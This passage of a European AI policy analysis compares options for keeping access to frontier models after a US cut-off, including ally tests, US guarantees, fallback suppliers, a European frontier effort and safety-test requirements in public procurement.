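The only nationality test ICLE would keep is one that excludes providers controlled by non-allied countries from Levels 3 and 4. The Commission would decide openly, on political grounds, which countries are allies. ICLE argues that an American company ordered to act against Europe can go to court and lobby against the order, whereas a Chinese company has little chance of refusing. It adds that being based in the EU is a poor test of whether a provider can be trusted, because a hostile state could set up a front company in a friendly member state.

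The June directive partly supports this. Fable 5 was back within three weeks, which fits ICLE's view that an ally's pressure tends to be open and reversible. But an ally still cut Europe off from a service that would have passed ICLE's test, and Anthropic complied at once.

The test would also be awkward to apply. Member states have reportedly just backed away from designating whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and a list of allies would offend the countries left off it. The United States would probably stay on the list whatever it did, because removing it would cause a diplomatic crisis, in which case the test would give little protection against American decisions.

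European cloud companies, whose interest is as clear as the Americans', want nearly the opposite. According to ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, 25 of their chief executives, coordinated by the trade body CISPE, asked the Commission to reserve a share of public contracts for European providers and exclude providers subject to foreign law.

### A promise of access from Washington

The US government could promise not to cut Europe off. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) considers European fears exaggerated but thinks such a promise would serve American interests, because the fears drive customers towards Chinese models. CEPA, a Washington think tank that promotes the transatlantic alliance, published the article.

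In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, made guaranteed access to chips and models his main request but did not get even an informal assurance. G7 governments also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that month. At the G7 summit, von der Leyen called safe use of the best models a "mutual interest", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

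Woodward and Rogoyski say a useful guarantee would contain published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier state breaks it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) also prioritizes guaranteed access to foreign models, because a European frontier project would cost so much. Its experts had no company or government funding, and the industry specialists consulted had no vote. Experts whose views appear in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* called weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones and wanted the EU to work out what leverage it has.

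An exemption for allies would not have been enough in June, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality and would have had trouble distinguishing Danish users from Russian ones. A guarantee would therefore also need a technical way to identify European customers, such as a register of verified customers that a developer could keep connected.

Enforcement is harder still. A treaty would be harder to abandon than an executive order, but it would be difficult to get through the US Senate. If the US agreed to negotiate, the EU could ask it to give ENISA and the AI Office early access for testing, like the access Anthropic promised to US government partners. That would make this one of the few proposals to improve both access and testing, though it would not keep data from American authorities.

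### American data centres as leverage

One proposal is to host much more American computing in Europe, on the reasoning that a promise is more reliable if breaking it is expensive. The proposal comes partly from Europe 2031, a fictional scenario of European decline that AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published in June, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) argues that control over computing power increasingly gives a continent geopolitical leverage.

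ICLE proposes that Europe offer American companies fast permits and grid connections for tens of gigawatts of data centres. In return, Europe would ask for assured access to frontier models and, if possible, copies of the weights on European soil. If the US government then cut off that access, it would put at risk computing power that American developers depend on.

Europe is far from having that leverage. On current plans, its share of the world's AI computing would stay at around 5%, according to AI World, and a developer could probably manage without 5% of its capacity. The Commission's impact assessment, cited by ICLE, found that connecting a data centre to the grid can take 3 to 10 years. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, considers land, water and power bigger obstacles than money or chips.

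In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, the blogger Frederike objects that chips are scarce, so every gigawatt of data centres built in Europe is one fewer in Virginia or the Gulf. Europe has more expensive electricity and slower permits, so it would have to offer American companies concessions to attract the data centres. That might use up its bargaining power and leave little for securing the guarantee.

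The June cut-off is also some evidence against the theory. The US government acted even though, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, American developers already earned growing revenue abroad. Commercial pressure may have shortened the cut-off but did not prevent it.

American companies would run these data centres, so the CLOUD Act would still apply. Weights stored in Europe would be easier for the AI Office to inspect, but sending them there could require a US export licence. The American cloud companies would gain land and electricity, and investors in AI could profit too.

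### Two suppliers and a rehearsed fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski mainly advise users to expect a cut-off and prepare for it. An organisation should have at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight model as a fallback. It should store the weights locally, have enough computing power to run the model, and regularly practise switching over. Where it can, it should also negotiate contracts that provide for notice and a transition period.

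Under this proposal, the two suppliers would ideally come from different "producer" states, meaning the United States and China. This is poor advice for a European hospital if it means sending patients' letters to a service in China. Mistral would be a more realistic second supplier, though a weaker one.

The fallback can be expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At an assumed €40,000 each, the chips alone would cost about €2.6 million, more than a single hospital would likely spend on emergency equipment. A hospital could instead keep a small model that fits on one GPU, or share a national facility. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build domestic capacity for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would make sense to use the fallback for routine work every day, so that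 staff find out whether it works before they need it.

New open-weight models could also become harder to get. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, by Kilo, a company that sells AI coding tools, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had discussed restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open ones. Moonshot has since published the weights of two strong models, so new releases have not stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that the US government was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models too. In either case, a copy already on the hospital's disks would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

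This is the only proposal that would have kept a European user working on 12 June without requiring a better European model. But the American supplier still handles the data on ordinary days, and the hospital has to test and monitor three models instead of one. Research could help with the fallback's safeguards. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes funding work on making open models safer to release.

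Woodward and Rogoyski report no conflict of interest and no outside funding. They also recommend more public support for AI research and teaching, which would benefit universities like theirs, but the advice about fallbacks does not depend on that.

### A European frontier effort

A European frontier model would remove the need for a foreign developer. European Commission officials included frontier AI among eight "grand challenges" in CADA's annexes, with a focus on reasoning, agents and models that combine text with images or sound. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Continent Action Plan* argues that Europe can be sure of keeping access only to technology it develops itself.

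The computing power is supposed to come from AI "gigafactories", very large data centres that the Commission announced in February 2025. The original plan was for up to five, with €20 billion of public and private money. By November 2026 von der Leyen was speaking of seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. If each has about 100,000 chips, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe, seven would have about 700,000. A single American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

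The programme is also late. ICLE cites reports from June that only two of the first five sites could find financing before 2028, and that the number of interested consortia had fallen from about 70 to about 10. The tender was still open in early November, according to Stroebele Romero.

The EU could afford to build one frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that such a model will cost one to three billion dollars in late 2027. But the EU would then have to pay for a more expensive successor every year and find people who know how to build it. The Centre for Future Generations observes that few European companies besides Mistral have the experience to use a gigafactory fully. The EU also has few good hosting providers. In *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, ICLE reports that an independent ranking of AI clusters placed only three EU-based providers in its top three tiers. Scaleway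 was the only one of those three to have won a place in the Commission's own cloud tender, which had four winners.

The Commission seems to be turning towards industrial AI instead. Its special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told commissioners to use AI to raise productivity rather than chase American and Chinese models, according to a Politico report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*. On 30 November he presented a blueprint that gives Europe 12 to 18 months to act. He thinks Europe is far behind in developing AI but can still benefit greatly from using it, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026).

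The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that the blueprint is not binding. Its goals are ambitious, however. Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing to grow from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If the world total quadrupled by then, Europe would need at least twelve times its current capacity. He also recommends European language models and specialised models for research and cybersecurity.

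Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial software. Stan (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that he got the post weeks after Siemens helped roll back the AI Act, and that critics saw this as giving lobbyists influence over policy. His advice could still be right, since European manufacturers have valuable data that American developers lack. But a model that optimises a production line cannot replace a general-purpose model if the US government cuts off a ministry's access to it.

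A successful European effort to build frontier models would help protect European data and reduce the risk of losing access, although its chips would still be American. It would not provide up-to-date capability for years, if ever. Testing would depend on the developer, but the EU could require it to publish full safety evaluations as a condition of public funding. Mistral would be the most obvious recipient.

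### Safety tests as a condition of purchase

The proposals so far mostly concern who controls a model and whether Europeans can use it. A public buyer could also refuse any model that lacks evidence of safety testing. Neither CADA's criteria nor the Commission's scoring system for its cloud tender requires such evidence.

The nearest European precedent is a set of voluntary contract clauses for buying AI, which a Commission-backed group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. For high-risk systems, the clauses require the supplier to manage risks, test the system and accept audits. They focus more on the finished system, such as a tool that ranks benefit claims, than on the dangerous abilities of the model inside it.

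A buyer could go further by borrowing from duties that developers and hosts already have or will probably soon have.

| What a buyer could demand | What it builds on |
|---|---|
| The safety report for the exact model version, without details that would help attackers | Reports that signatories of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office |
| The names of outside evaluators and a list of what they tested | The Code's rule on independent evaluation |
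| Notice of serious incidents within days | Incident reports to the AI Office |
| Six months of logs, and a named person who checks them | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027 |
| A replacement model that the host has tried out | CADA's plans for replacing foreign software |
| New tests after fine-tuning or a change of version | No general duty, but fine-tuning can weaken safeguards |

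Public buyers' demands would have to be proportionate, since EU purchasing law requires conditions to relate to the contract. A tourist office buying a chatbot could reasonably ask whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, but could hardly insist on tests of whether the chatbot helps people make biological weapons.

Open-weight models need a different arrangement, because Moonshot, which develops Kimi, has no contract with a hospital that uses a downloaded copy of the model. The host would have to supply the evidence, from published evaluations or from tests it paid for. A small host could not afford to test every new version, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have most of the documents. A strict requirement could therefore push buyers back towards American suppliers, which would work against the aims of sovereignty policy.

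Shared testing would reduce that problem. A public institute could test each widely used version once and let every buyer rely on the results. It could also set the pass mark, since a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to know whether a 200-page safety report shows that a model is safe enough. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, including the skilled staff for it, would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year. Testing companies and developers that already publish a lot would benefit from the requirement.

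### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Stops foreign access to data? | Survives a cut-off? | Gives current capability? | Keeps the model tested and monitored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-held keys and confidential computing | Yes for stored files, mostly for prompts | No | Yes, where developers offer it | Testing unchanged; monitoring harder |
| Sorting by ally and adversary | No, without other safeguards | No | Yes | Developers' own checks continue |
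| US access guarantee | No | As long as the US keeps its word | Yes | Could include early European testing |
| American data centres in Europe | No | Makes one less likely | Yes | Could make inspection easier |
| Two suppliers and a fallback | Only for work on the fallback | Yes, at lower quality | Yes, until the cut-off | More models to test; user monitors the fallback |
| European frontier effort | Yes, with a European host | Yes, until it needs new foreign chips | Not for years | Depends on the developer and funding conditions |
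| Safety tests in purchasing | No | No | Yes, unless the best model lacks evidence | Yes, if buyers can judge the evidence |

No proposal has a clear yes in every column, but several work well together. A hospital could use an American model for everyday work that is not too sensitive, run its most confidential letters on a local model that also serves as the fallback, and demand test results for both. It would not have to wait for Washington to act or for a gigafactory to be built. The drawbacks would be weaker AI for the confidential letters and more work for the hospital's IT staff.

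Privacy and monitoring are the hardest to combine, because an investigator cannot check a suspicious conversation if nobody kept it. One compromise is to store the logs in Europe, encrypted with the hospital's key, and let the developer's reviewers see a conversation only after an alarm and with the hospital's consent. AWS and Anthropic's system for keeping Fable 5's safety logs in an environment the customer controls is a step toward this. The hospital would need someone on call to answer requests for consent, including on weekends, because reviewers cannot stop an attack if they have to wait days for access.
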